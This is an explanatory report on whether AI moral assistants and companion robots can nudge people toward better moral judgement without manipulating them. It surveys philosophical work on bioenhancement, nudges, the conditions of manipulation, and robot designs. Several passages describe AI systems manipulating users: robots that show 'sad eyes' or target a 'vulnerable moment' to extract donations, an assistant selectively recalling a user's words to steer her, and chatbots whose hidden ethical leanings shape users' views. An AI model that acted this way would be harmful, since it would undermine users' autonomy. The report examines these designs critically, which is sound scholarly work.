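# Moral virtual assistants: can an AI nudge people into better moral judgement without manipulating them?

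## What a moral virtual assistant is and why its nudges are disputed

A moral virtual assistant is an AI system, usually a conversational one, meant to improve its user's moral judgement or conduct. Most of the literature on these assistants is about designs, and Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, knew of no tool developed specifically for moral enhancement. People already take their moral problems to general-purpose chatbots, mostly without telling anyone. Richter (2026) notes this with some concern in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, because developers did not make the chatbots for that purpose.

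Suppose a user tells her assistant that she plans to report a colleague for padding his expense claims. The assistant could tell her that this is fraud and that she should report him. It could ask a question, such as how she knows the claims were false. Or it could remind her that last week, after her own manager had disciplined her without a hearing, she said people deserve a chance to explain themselves first.

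If she trusts the assistant, the verdict settles the matter for her, while the question leaves it open. The reminder is harder to classify. It accurately repeats her own words, and she can ignore it. But it also works on her wish to be consistent, and to look consistent, which would influence her whether or not last week's remark was sensible. Such a reminder is a nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that makes one response more likely. Philosophers disagree over whether an assistant could use nudges to make people morally better without manipulating them.

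### From drugs to software

The idea of using technology to improve people morally is older than chatbots. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) trace the current debate to two papers on biological enhancement in the same 2008 journal issue, one by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu and the other by Thomas Douglas.

Persson and Savulescu argued that human moral psychology developed in small groups whose tools could affect only their immediate surroundings, but now has to cope with nuclear and biological weapons. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) adds that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu thought moral education was probably too weak to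 contain the risk of catastrophe, so they wanted research into genetic and other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defended a much more modest proposal. He imagined a man, Smith, who freely takes a pill that has no side effects and weakens a "counter-moral" emotion, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violence. Douglas argued that if a woman in the same position has a moral reason to weaken the same emotion by reflection and effort, Smith has a reason to take the pill.

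The bioethicist John Harris objected to both proposals. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he replied that racial aversion is unlikely to resemble a fear of spiders. It usually rests on false beliefs, for which the remedy is education, perhaps with some general help to the intellect. He doubted that a drug could remove bad aversions without also removing good ones, such as aversion to a person who tortures someone's family. He also thought that virtue requires the "freedom to fall", meaning that a person who cannot choose wrongly earns no credit for choosing well.

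In a 2014 review of 85 publications, Specker and colleagues concluded that many writers overestimated what the interventions could do and that remarkably few had considered safety.

Some philosophers then turned to AI. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, presented it as the safer route because software can help people reason without altering the biology behind their motives. They also objected to hormones such as oxytocin, which researchers had considered as a way to promote trust and cooperation, because trusting untrustworthy people is not a moral improvement. Morality also requires people to interpret situations, deliberate and have reasons for what they do, and a conversation can at least try to train those abilities. They admitted that an assistant that works on reasoning does nothing directly about strong emotions or a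 weak will, but they hoped that good arguments would partly address these problems.

### What has to get better

The change of technology brought a change of target, and whether a given assistant enhances anyone depends on which target one has in mind. For Douglas, the target is motives. In his account, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. The sum matters because a change can improve some motives and spoil others. He explicitly does not claim that such a person will act better. For Berber, who follows the bioethicist David DeGrazia, an enhancement aims to improve a person's moral capacities, and better motives and behaviour should follow. *Moral Neuroenhancement*, by Douglas, Earp and Savulescu, uses the term more loosely, to mean very roughly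 the deliberate improvement of someone's "character, motives, or behavior", so better conduct alone could count.

These definitions diverge over the God Machine, an imaginary computer that Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. The machine monitors every human mind, and when somebody is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, it changes that person's mind without their noticing. People would behave far better in such a world than in ours, but Persson and Savulescu do not count such a mechanism as moral enhancement, because it does not improve the motivation to do right. They would still want the machine, for the sake of the victims. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, agrees that it is not moral enhancement and also thinks it monstrous. For him, being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, and people under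 the machine's control merely happen to do no evil.

Specker and colleagues report that Douglas and Harris would disagree about whether a drug that reduces violent aggression counts as moral enhancement. Douglas would say it does if it led to less immoral behaviour, while Harris would also require a change in the person's moral reasoning. They disagree partly about what morality is, since Douglas gives feelings weight in their own right and Harris wants reason to check them.

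Obedience makes it hard to say whether an assistant has morally improved its user. Suppose a user reports her colleague because the assistant told her to, and reporting him was right. Her conduct has improved, but Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, would deny that she is morally enhanced, because her dispositions have not changed and she would be back where she started if she lost access to the assistant. Conversely, a user's capacities might improve without changing her conduct, if she learns to find every hole in her own arguments but goes on doing whatever suits her.

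In *On Defining Moral Enhancement*, Raus, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) sorted the definitions then in use and found them much more normative than people usually suggest. That seems right, because anyone who defines enhancement by conduct already has a reason to build machines that give orders, while defining it by capacities is a reason not to build them.

### Nudges and the two ways of thinking

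The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge predictably influences what people choose by changing how the choice appears to them, without removing any option or substantially changing the incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake or taxing it heavily is not. "Choice architecture" is the wider term for the setting in which people decide, such as the order of the dishes or a pre-ticked box on a form. Every choice has such a setting, and a person who arranges it on purpose is a choice architect.

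Nudges influence people because much human thinking is automatic, meaning that it is fast, effortless and largely unconscious. Reflective thinking is slow, deliberate and tiring. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for these two kinds of thinking. Automatic thinking relies on shortcuts, or heuristics, which save time and often give the right answer. But they also go wrong in predictable ways, as when somebody judges a stranger by a stereotype, and a choice architect can use that predictability. Some nudges only trigger a shortcut. Others use an automatic reaction to make a person stop and think, or supply information at a useful moment.

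Critics of nudging worry about autonomy, which means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasons. Berber distinguishes three senses of the word in this debate: freedom from coercion, freedom to choose wrongly, and self-direction, which includes freedom from manipulation. A nudge coerces nobody and leaves the wrong choice available, so the argument is mostly about self-direction.

### Machines that decide, advise or question

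Designs differ in how much the assistant leaves to its user. Lara and Deckers call a system "exhaustive" if it takes over moral decisions entirely, so that people only have to do as it says. In the direct version a brain implant might steer their behaviour, and in the indirect version a machine or a political system would punish departures from the machine's judgement. The idea comes from machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. The computer scientist James Gips described robots whose decisions would be impartial and consistent, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich went further, saying that humanity should make way for ethical robots.

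Lara and Deckers raise five objections of unequal strength. One is that people disagree about which moral theory to install. They cite a survey by MIT researchers that put driverless-car dilemmas to more than two million people around the world and found that moral judgements varied significantly between cultures. They think offering a choice of machines, one utilitarian and another Kantian, would make matters worse, because people who had handed over their judgement to different systems could never agree. They also object that designers make mistakes and circuits fail.

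Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer cannot be a moral agent, but their argument is dated. They imagine a man who likes mussels and finds some unknown, mussel-like animals on a beach. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop, whereas a computer would go on treating them as mussels because it works from parameters that somebody fixed in advance. This describes a rule-based program fairly well, but not current language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples. A chatbot that read about talking shellfish would be unlikely to recommend boiling them. The example does not settle whether such a system has the emotional sensitivity that Lara and Deckers think moral judgement requires.

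The two remaining objections are stronger because they apply even if the machine works well. The first is that moral progress needs people who dissent. If a nineteenth-century society had handed its moral decisions to a machine, its views on slavery and on women might never have changed. A defender could answer that engineers would update the system, but someone who had kept reasoning without it would have to judge that it needed updating. Lara and Deckers call the last objection the death of morality. People who only carry out instructions stop practising moral judgement and may lose the skill, and their trust in the machine is blind faith even when its instructions are correct.

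Berber assumes for the sake of argument that the machine is morally superior, and concludes that it would quickly and tangibly improve what people do but weaken their self-direction and skills. She finds the same trade-off across the field, where designs that respect autonomy more have less certain results.

An "auxiliary" assistant leaves more to the user, who supplies the values while the machine works out what they imply in a particular case. If she has said that she cares about animal welfare, it tells her which eggs to buy. Lara and Deckers still find her role too passive, because she can accept the recommendation without understanding how it follows from her values, and nothing prompts her to question those values. They propose a "Socratic" assistant that would ask why she thinks what she thinks, what she means by a word, or whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. She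 would reach her own conclusion, without the assistant deciding for her or advising her.

Lara and Deckers treat their Socratic assistant as an improved kind of auxiliary assistant, so "auxiliary" can refer to either the Socratic design or the one it improves on. Berber renames the three kinds "substitutive", "value-driven" and "value-open". These names are clearer, but the older ones remain common.

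### Education or manipulation

A nudge could accompany either the advice or the questions. Unlike the placement of fruit in the cafeteria, which only needs to get a customer to take an apple today, a moral assistant's nudges would be part of an educational tool. They would influence behaviour through lasting habits of decision that people acquire by using the assistant, such as hearing the other side before accusing anyone. The question is whether such nudges can improve a person morally without an unacceptable loss of autonomy. The optimistic answer is that they can, if the designers choose the nudges well and attach them to an assistant that is not designed to promote particular moral conclusions.

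There is a good case for calling this education. Teachers remind pupils of what they said before and time their questions for effect, and few people think this violates the pupils' autonomy. A habit of hearing the other side also stays with the user when the assistant is switched off, so it does not leave her dependent as obedience would. Landes and colleagues distinguish between telling someone that it is raining and pointing at the window so that she can see for herself. When she looks, what she learns rests on her own eyes rather than the speaker's authority. A reminder that sends the user back to her own reasons is like pointing at the window.

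The same features also support the charge of manipulation. A cafeteria that misleads a customer affects what she eats for lunch, but a changed pattern of decision-making carries over into situations that no designer foresaw, and it may alter the standards by which she would later judge whether the influence had been welcome. She may also not know whose standards it reflects. Richter warns that the ethical assumptions in chatbots usually go unstated, that recent versions of ChatGPT have tended towards utilitarian answers, and that this can guide users' judgement without their awareness. Influence looks like manipulation when it serves aims that are not the person's own, when she cannot readily see how it works, or when she cannot easily resist it. An assistant's influence could meet any of these conditions even if everything the assistant said were true.

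The reminder about the expense claims shows how easily an assistant could steer its user. Last week the user said that people deserve a chance to explain themselves. Suppose that in the same conversation she also said that people who keep quiet about fraud share the blame for it. The assistant could honestly remind her of either remark. The first would probably lead her to talk to her colleague and the second to report him, and the assistant would have chosen which one to bring up.

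## Government nudges: steering a choice without training the chooser

Governments were choosing which true facts to mention long before anyone proposed a moral assistant. When the British tax office wrote to people it suspected of avoiding tax, it told them that most of their fellow citizens had paid on time, rather than dwelling on the penalties. Few people like being the odd one out, and the letter worked, even though recipients could ignore it just as a user can ignore an assistant's reminder.

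Much of the debate about whether nudges are manipulative began with public policies like these. Most of it also applies to an assistant, even though a tax office only has to collect the tax, not make the taxpayer a fairer person.

### Three ways to nudge

Under automatic enrolment, an employer puts new staff into the pension scheme unless they ask to stay out. Many people never get round to asking, so they end up in it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) point out that this raises the number of people in the scheme, but not necessarily how much they pay into it. Automatic enrolment is a type 1 nudge, which steers behaviour without reflection by triggering a mental shortcut. Here the shortcut is to accept whatever happens if one does nothing.

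Hansen and Jespersen (2013) introduced this label in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, along with "type 2" for nudges that use an automatic reaction to make a person stop and reflect. Their main example of type 2 is the picture of a fly in a urinal. The fly automatically catches a man's eye, and he then notices what he is doing and usually takes aim, which keeps the floor cleaner. Hansen and Jespersen count aiming as a conscious decision, if a "low-level" one. But it falls well short of moral reflection, since a man could aim at the fly for years without thinking about the cleaner.

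Type 3 nudges inform people, remind them or give them time to cool off, without exploiting mental shortcuts. A sign warning that a river is dangerous keeps most people out of the water because they do not want to drown. Hansen and Jespersen would not call this a nudge, because they think all nudges act on automatic thinking. Other philosophers use the word more broadly, which is convenient when discussing moral assistants, since these would do a lot of informing and reminding.

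The tax letter does not fit neatly into any one type. Hansen and Jespersen assign type 2 to a similar case, in which a public agency tells households how their energy use compares with other people's. The tax letter is also type 2 for a recipient who wonders whether he is leaving others to pay his share. For one who pays because everyone else does, without thinking about it, the letter is a type 1 nudge. Someone who had believed that hardly anyone paid on time learns a relevant fact from it. The type therefore depends on how the recipient thinks about the letter, which the tax office cannot tell from the payments.

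Getting people to reflect doesn't guarantee that they reflect well. A doctor can say that nine in ten patients survive an operation or that one in ten die. The patient may think about it for days, but the doctor's wording has already influenced how she sees the facts. Hansen and Jespersen class such framing as a type 2 nudge because it engages reflection. They still call it "manipulation of choice", because only a very cautious or suspicious patient would notice the effect of the wording.

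### The case for steering people

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it lets a government steer people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because people keep all their options. The government is supposed to go by people's own idea of what is good for them. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* compares nudges to GPS devices, which help people get where they want to go. Many employees think they ought to save more but never do. Automatic enrolment in a savings scheme would make them better off "as judged by themselves", and anyone who disagrees can leave.

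Thaler and Sunstein argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally, so it makes no sense to oppose nudging as such. Hansen and Jespersen think this confuses accidental influence with intentional influence. They argue that the first being unavoidable does not justify the second, just as the fact that everyone dies does not justify killing. A badly designed form may happen to keep people out of a pension, but someone who designs a form to influence people is responsible for the result.

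They are also unimpressed by the freedom to opt out, because the case for nudging is that people often fail to do what they themselves think best. An employee who would never have got round to joining the scheme will probably never get round to leaving it, even if it does not suit her. Although she is free to leave in principle, the nudge works because she is unlikely to do so.

The appeal to people's own judgement has limits too. Employees differ, and a pension default that suits most of them may tie up money that a few urgently need to pay off debts. The tax letter is not paternalistic, because it costs the recipient money and benefits everyone who depends on taxes. It has to be justified by the fact that he owes the tax. Moral nudges will often resemble the letter more than the pension, since doing the right thing can leave a person worse off by her own judgement. A designer of moral nudges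 therefore cannot simply borrow the defence of libertarian paternalism, and needs another reason to think that the aim is the user's own.

### Whether nudges bypass reflection

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) objects to how nudges get people to act. He describes customers who add an expensive radio when they buy a car but would never spend that much on the same radio the next day. If someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. They do not endorse the pattern once they see it, and Bovens thinks the same is true of people who respond to nudges. A student may take the fruit because it comes first in the line, but she would not offer that as a reason for eating it. To that extent, she is not acting autonomously. Bovens adds that such techniques "work better in the dark". The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make the complaint part of their definition of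 nudges. People's decision-making has flaws, they argue, and nudges "work by making use of those flaws". They consider this disrespectful because it treats people as unable to decide rationally about their own affairs.

It can be hard to tell whether the objection applies to a particular nudge. In the Save More Tomorrow scheme, employees agree now to put next year's pay rise into their pensions. They agree much more readily than they would once the rise had reached their pay cheques, because people find it easier to give up money they have never held, and easier to be strong-willed about the future than about today. Bovens suspects that fewer would agree if someone explained this to them. Hansen and Jespersen reply that the scheme is so open that critics fail to recognise it as a nudge, since it only involves asking people about saving and letting them answer. Both seem partly right. An employee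 can easily see what the scheme is for, but she probably cannot see why she agrees to save from next year's pay when she would have refused to save from this month's.

A defender of nudges can reply that a cafeteria customer who always takes whatever is nearest is using a shortcut, whether the manager put fruit there on purpose or it got there by chance. The nudge therefore doesn't make him reflect any less. This is right about the cafeteria, but sometimes the alternative to a nudge is a real decision. A government that wants more organ donors can presume consent unless people object, or it can require applicants for a driving licence to answer "yes", "no" or "undecided". Presumed consent removes an occasion to think that the licence question would provide.

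Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, goes further and denies that well-designed nudges bypass reasoning. People tend to take a default as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often sensible. He discusses an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists. Of those who had to decide for themselves, 54% would have ordered a CT scan, while of those who learned that somebody had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, but Levy thinks the specialists were right to treat a colleague's decision as evidence. He accepts that a nudge can still undermine autonomy, but thinks it does so by giving people a bad reason, much as a lie does.

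This argument is most convincing when the designer is honest and knows the subject, as one hopes is true of whoever sets a pension default. It is less convincing for ballot papers, which Levy also discusses. Candidates at the top of the list gain a few extra votes, even though the order is alphabetical or drawn at random and nobody is recommending them. Levy answers that a mechanism for following recommendations can misfire and still be part of reasoning. That may be so, but voters who do not notice the mechanism cannot correct it.

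Defaults face a further difficulty if the aim is moral improvement. If a default is a kind of testimony, then accepting it is a kind of deference, like taking someone's word about the rain in Landes and colleagues' example. Deferring may be rational, but it may not improve the person's moral judgement.

### Three conditions of manipulation

People can manipulate each other with good reasons as well as bad ones, so manipulation needs a separate test. Part of that test is whose aims the influence serves. Influence fails this part if it serves alien criteria, which are aims or values that come from the influencer and not from the person influenced. A shop that puts sweets beside the till is serving its own profits. Automatic enrolment passes only for employees who want to save. The tax letter passes only if the recipient accepts that he ought to pay his share.

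An influence can also be manipulative because people cannot see it. Thaler and Sunstein hope to prevent this with the publicity principle, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government from adopting a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. A government that broke the principle would risk embarrassment and, more seriously, would be treating its citizens as tools.

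Suppose a government announces that it will put subliminal messages, too brief for anyone to notice, into television programmes to get people to brush their teeth. It could easily defend this in public, since clean teeth are good for everyone and it has been open about its methods. The policy therefore satisfies the publicity principle. But viewers could never tell whether a programme contained a message, or whether the message was about teeth or the next election. According to Hansen and Jespersen, Thaler and Sunstein tend to reject subliminal advertising even when a government discloses it, because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". Thaler and Sunstein evidently think transparency requires more than the publicity principle does.

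But a rule that people must be able to see every nudge at work would forbid too much. Hansen and Jespersen point out that it would rule out smaller plates in a canteen, which diners rarely notice. They require only that an attentive person could recognise the nudge's aim and method with little effort, which is close to what this report calls weak transparency. The fly in the urinal meets this requirement. Opt-out organ donation does not, in their view, because hardly anyone outside the field thinks much about the default on a donor register. They would have an employer who introduces smaller plates tell the staff what he is doing and why. This would help more than announcing the subliminal messages, because diners can check their plates.

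Seeing an influence does not always help a person resist it. In Philadelphia, road planners marked half a mile of street with ten sets of illusions that looked like speed bumps. A month later, the average speed had fallen from 38 miles per hour to 23. A driver understands the trick as soon as she has passed over it, but by then she has already braked. Being hard to resist is therefore a separate condition of manipulation. An influence is easily resistible if the person can decline it in practice, not only in principle. To do that, she must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the reaction it exploits.

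De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a person can easily resist a nudge even if she could not easily become aware of the facts about it. On their view, how transparent a nudge is has little to do with how easy it is to resist. For example, a diner who dislikes fruit will walk past it without knowing that anybody arranged the counter.

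Several theorists of manipulation would reject at least one of these conditions. Hansen and Jespersen require only transparency. They say the painted speed bumps influence drivers without manipulating them psychologically, though they admit that drivers can hardly help braking. They treat whose ends a nudge serves as a separate question. Levy would presumably care more about whether a nudge conveys a good reason than about whether anyone can see the nudge.

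Philosophers who think of manipulation as tricking someone into a mistake have reason to reject the condition about alien criteria. A vegetarian who gives a meat-eater an honest argument is promoting values the meat-eater does not hold, and nobody would call that manipulation. A man who lies to his brother to get him to a doctor is manipulating him, even if the brother knows he ought to go. Those who count emotional pressure as manipulation would also deny that manipulation has to be hidden, because a guilt trip can be obvious to its victim.

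The conditions work reasonably well together as a test, though they do not make a good definition. The test catches both the lie to the brother, which is not transparent, and an effective guilt trip, which is hard to resist. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms, as with the vegetarian, so an influence that fails one condition may still be innocent. An influence that meets all of them is hard to call manipulative.

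### Improving the choice or the person

A welfare nudge succeeds when it leads people to a better choice. If employees retire on decent pensions without ever having read the scheme's rules, automatic enrolment has done everything its designers wanted. An educational nudge succeeds only if people go on to decide better when nobody is nudging them. By that standard, automatic enrolment achieves nothing, and the tax letter would succeed only if some recipients paid on time in later years, without a letter, because they had come to see why they should.

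Bovens makes a similar distinction when he asks whether nudges change what people prefer. If a student takes the healthy snack from a rearranged counter but goes back to ice cream everywhere else, it would be odd for her to say she prefers healthy snacks. But he accepts that repeated nudges can change her preferences, since she might discover that she likes the food, get used to it, or begin to think of herself as someone who eats well.

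Other interventions, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call boosts, train a competence that the person can then use alone. One of their examples is the ability to understand medical statistics. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 9% of healthy people, it is hard to see from these percentages how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. It is much easier if one imagines 1,000 people. Ten of them are ill, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 people with positive results are ill, or about 9%.

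A leaflet that gives numbers of people instead of percentages helps its readers with one decision. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost and say it largely overlaps with reminders, warnings and other "educative" nudges, which are roughly those of type 3. A long-term boost would teach people to convert the percentages themselves. They cite an experiment in which people learned to do this from a computer tutorial and did just as well 15 weeks later.

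Boosts are less likely than nudges to meet the conditions of manipulation. People have to cooperate to learn, so they know someone is trying to teach them and can refuse. Once they have the skill, they can use it for whatever aims they have. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that boosts work better than nudges. They sketch a pension boost that would combine simple financial rules of thumb with practice in imagining one's future self, but leave open whether people would save more with it than under Save More Tomorrow.

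The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that enthusiasts for nudging have given up on teaching too soon. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, he objects to justifying nudges by people's lack of rationality, though not to nudges themselves. He argues that this justification "misleadingly suggests" that educating people is hopeless, and that it blames individual minds for problems that institutions help to cause. Anyone who wants to build a moral assistant has to agree with him at least that people can learn. But in the medical example a teacher can check the pupil's progress against a correct answer, and it is much less clear what the equivalent would be in ethics.

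### How large the effects are and how long they last

Nudges seem to have less effect than their early advocates thought. Dung (2025) reviews the dispute in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. In a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43), equivalent to about six and a half points on an IQ test. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so this average is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues corrected for moderate publication bias and got 0.31. Maier and colleagues argued that the bias was severe and that no evidence of any effect remained after an appropriate correction. Dung notes that Mertens and colleagues did not dispute the substance of this criticism in their reply.

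Trials that are reported regardless of their results are better evidence. DellaVigna and Linos had access to all 126 trials by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, and compared them with studies in academic journals. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. The nudge units' trials were also far larger, averaging about 10,000 participants, compared with fewer than 500 in the journal studies. An effect of 1.4 points may still be worth having if the nudge costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. Some nudges probably work much better than average, but Dung thinks it is still very uncertain which ones.

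Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, because their benefits shrink and their moral drawbacks do not shrink to the same degree. That seems right about transparency, since a hidden nudge is just as hidden when it fails. It is less obvious about resistibility. Most people appear to resist weak nudges, which could make them less objectionable, but we cannot tell from an average effect of 1.4 points whether those people noticed the nudge and declined it, never noticed it, or would have done the same thing anyway.

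Evidence on whether the effects outlast the nudge is harder to find. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose using persistence to tell nudges from boosts. An intervention was probably a nudge if people return to their old behaviour when the policy-maker removes it, and more likely a boost if they keep up the new behaviour. This is a rule for classifying interventions, not a finding about what happens when governments withdraw them. They accept that a nudge people meet every day, or for years, might create a routine that continues without it, and they regard this as an open empirical question.

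A nudge may also lose its effect while it is still in place. Regular drivers on the Philadelphia street could learn to ignore the painted bumps, and Hansen and Jespersen worry that they might then ignore real ones.

The effects of a default can last for decades, but that does not show that the person has changed. An employee may stay in a pension scheme for thirty years because she never filled in the form to leave. If she then moved to an employer whose staff must apply to join the pension scheme, the same inertia could keep her out.

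## Robots that nudge people towards fairness, empathy or Stoic calm

In *Robotic Nudges* (2016), the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin ask whether engineers may build companion robots that make their owners more socially just, a more ambitious nudge than a pension default. Such a robot would share its owner's home for years, perhaps as a friend or carer, and would influence the owner through its face, posture and movements as well as speech.

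### A robot that smiles when a child shares

The main example is a robot that joins children at play. When a child shares a toy, the robot smiles or otherwise encourages her. When she refuses, it imitates disappointment. It might also nudge her to play with children she does not usually play with.

Borenstein and Arkin rely on research by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues, who suggest that a dislike of inequality develops between the ages of three and eight and tends to go together with favouritism towards one's own group. The robot would encourage the dislike of inequality and discourage the favouritism. They hope that children would form fewer rigid cliques and that this would carry over into adulthood.

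The justification comes from Rawls, whose second principle of justice allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. Rawls was writing about how to arrange a society, which is very different from deciding who gets the toy digger. Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, points out that many ethical theories could recommend the same attitudes. Borenstein and Arkin would probably accept this, since they use Rawls "mainly for illustrative purposes" and agree that engineers could encode a different theory.

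They say less about what the robot would need to perceive. It would have to tell one child from another and judge when a reaction was appropriate, which they thought robots could already do to some degree. But a child who refuses to share may have a fair reason. It may be her turn with the toy digger, or the other child may have broken the last one. If the robot looked disappointed anyway, it would be teaching her to give in.

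The robot would nudge adults too. It might find a free evening in its owner's diary and suggest that she help with an adult literacy campaign. It might tap a parent who is working to point out that his child has been watching television alone for hours. Borenstein and Arkin think he might take this as a comment on his parenting. They also recognise that such nudges, like the tax letter, go beyond paternalism.

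### Sad eyes and charitable donations

In a second paper, *Nudging for Good* (2016), Borenstein and Arkin turn from justice to empathy, by which they mean seeing the world from another person's perspective and sharing that person's emotional state. They hope that a robot's owner would give more to charity if she had more empathy. The robot would build a profile of her to choose its suggestions. If heart disease ran in her family, for example, it might suggest a heart charity. It would also track her mood and daily rhythms to find a time when she was receptive. It would look happy if she gave, and show disappointment through "sad eyes" or its posture if she didn't.

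Borenstein and Arkin accept that a donation is poor evidence of empathy, because people also give out of guilt or to reduce their taxes. Sad eyes seem at least as likely to produce guilt as empathy. More empathy may not be an improvement either. Borenstein and Arkin mention critics who argue that empathy leads to favouritism, because people feel it more easily for some than for others. The heart charity example has this problem, since the robot appeals to the owner's concern for her own relatives. Fostering empathy this way could strengthen the favouritism that the toy-sharing robot is meant to reduce.

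Borenstein and Arkin offer ten questions for judging a nudge, including whether the person is aware of it, whether it engages rational thinking, whether the person can avoid it, and whether their age or circumstances make them easy to manipulate. Their own robot falls short on some of these. They write that a donation becomes more likely if the robot can detect a "vulnerable moment" for its message. At such a moment, an owner may know that the robot is asking for money and still find it hard to refuse.

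They did not expect the robots of 2016 to have a lasting effect on anyone's character, partly because those robots could not keep up a conversation for long. Chatbots now can, so that reason no longer applies. But a well-timed appeal for money would not become moral education just because the robot making it was better at conversation.

### What a face and body add

Both papers exclude chatbots and focus on machines with bodies. A robot can point at things, pat someone on the back or follow them from room to room, and Borenstein and Arkin think its physical presence gives it more influence than an app. They also suspect subtle cues may work better than a lecture. The robotic dinosaur Pleo cries out as though in pain when somebody pushes it over, which noticeably affects people who see it.

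Such cues work because people respond to faces and voices before thinking about what produces them. Borenstein and Arkin warn that a user may believe a smiling robot is happy about her donation when it feels nothing. The smile is transparent in one sense, since she can easily see its purpose, but she may respond to it because she wrongly believes the robot is happy. By contrast, a friend who looks hurt usually feels hurt.

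*Can You Help Me* (2026) found that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help, and felt closer to it when the request was emotional than when the robot only disclosed an emotion. However, *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* (Martin, MacIntyre and colleagues, 2020) found that a robot's friendliness and expressiveness did not make young children more likely to help it.

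### Stoic exercises with a robot

Klincewicz thinks that both of Borenstein and Arkin's robots depend on answers to moral questions that philosophers have not settled. He would rather train the psychological capacities people need to make moral decisions, such as taking another person's perspective. His robot would prompt its user to do exercises from the ancient Stoics, who taught people to examine their emotions and not waste effort on things they could not control.

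Suppose the user who is angry about her colleague's expense claims has such a robot. It records which topics and situations upset her and how her body reacted. When the colleague comes up, it asks how much of the matter is under her control. If it detects that she is angry or about to be, it prompts her to think about what caused the anger and whether it is reasonable. In the evening it helps her review the day, perhaps by asking about lunch with a colleague or a small frustration at home. If software that analyses her language finds that she keeps going over what she should have said, the robot suggests something positive about the situation.

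Another exercise is to imagine losing something dear. Epictetus advised people who were fond of a ceramic cup to remind themselves that it was only a cup, so that they would not be upset if it broke. He recommended the same for wives and children. Klincewicz recognises that a robot is unlikely to do any good by asking a happily married father what he would do if his family were dead. He suggests giving the robot a ranked list of what the user values, which a psychologist could sort into suitable and unsuitable subjects for the exercise.

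These nudges are mostly type 3, but Klincewicz hopes that repeated reflection will eventually change the user's automatic responses too, so that she becomes less angry to begin with.

He calls his approach "more theory-neutral" because a capacity such as perspective-taking is useful whichever moral theory is correct, so engineers need not wait for philosophers to agree. He adds that the exercises can help people who are not Stoics. He admits the approach is not completely neutral, since anyone who chooses a capacity to train assumes it matters to morality. But he thinks the main moral theories would roughly agree on which decisions are moral ones.

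There is little evidence that the exercises would improve anyone morally. Klincewicz cites the success of cognitive behavioural therapy, which has Stoic roots, in treating anxiety and depression as indirect evidence that Stoic exercises could change moral behaviour. But a person can become less anxious without becoming kinder or fairer.

Klincewicz does have a measure of moral progress, which is how far a person's concern extends beyond herself. It comes from the Stoic idea of *oikeiosis*, a process in which people come to regard more and more of the world as their own concern. The philosopher Hierocles pictured this as a series of circles, with oneself at the centre, then close family, more distant relatives and neighbours, and finally the whole human race. Researchers could at least test whether a user's concern reaches further out. However, none of the exercises directly involves considering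 people in the outer circles, and a user could review her day every evening without thinking about anyone she had not met.

Klincewicz accepts that all the exercises would also work in an ordinary computer program. He defends the robot by arguing that its smile or nod can engage people emotionally, and that it can spend more time with them than a therapist could. He also suggests that people who are aggressive towards others may react less badly to a prompt from a machine. He concedes that spending the same money on teachers and therapists might achieve as much or more.

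### The designer's values and the adult's

Both proposals face the objection that the designer decides what counts as moral improvement. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, makes this objection to Borenstein and Arkin, arguing that their nudges use a person's automatic responses to get her to accept the designer's aims without thinking about them. He thinks Klincewicz's Stoic nudges, by contrast, encourage reflection and remove emotional obstacles to it, so they do not harm autonomy and may even improve it.

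Lara's favourable view of the Stoic robot seems too generous. Stoicism is a view of how to live that plenty of people reject. Someone who thinks that grief is part of love, or that anger is the right response to cruelty, may not want a machine to treat either as a disturbance. The exercise can also succeed in calming a user without improving her judgement. Once the user with the dishonest colleague calms down, she may ask for his side of the story before she reports him, but she may instead conclude that other people's honesty is not under her control and do nothing.

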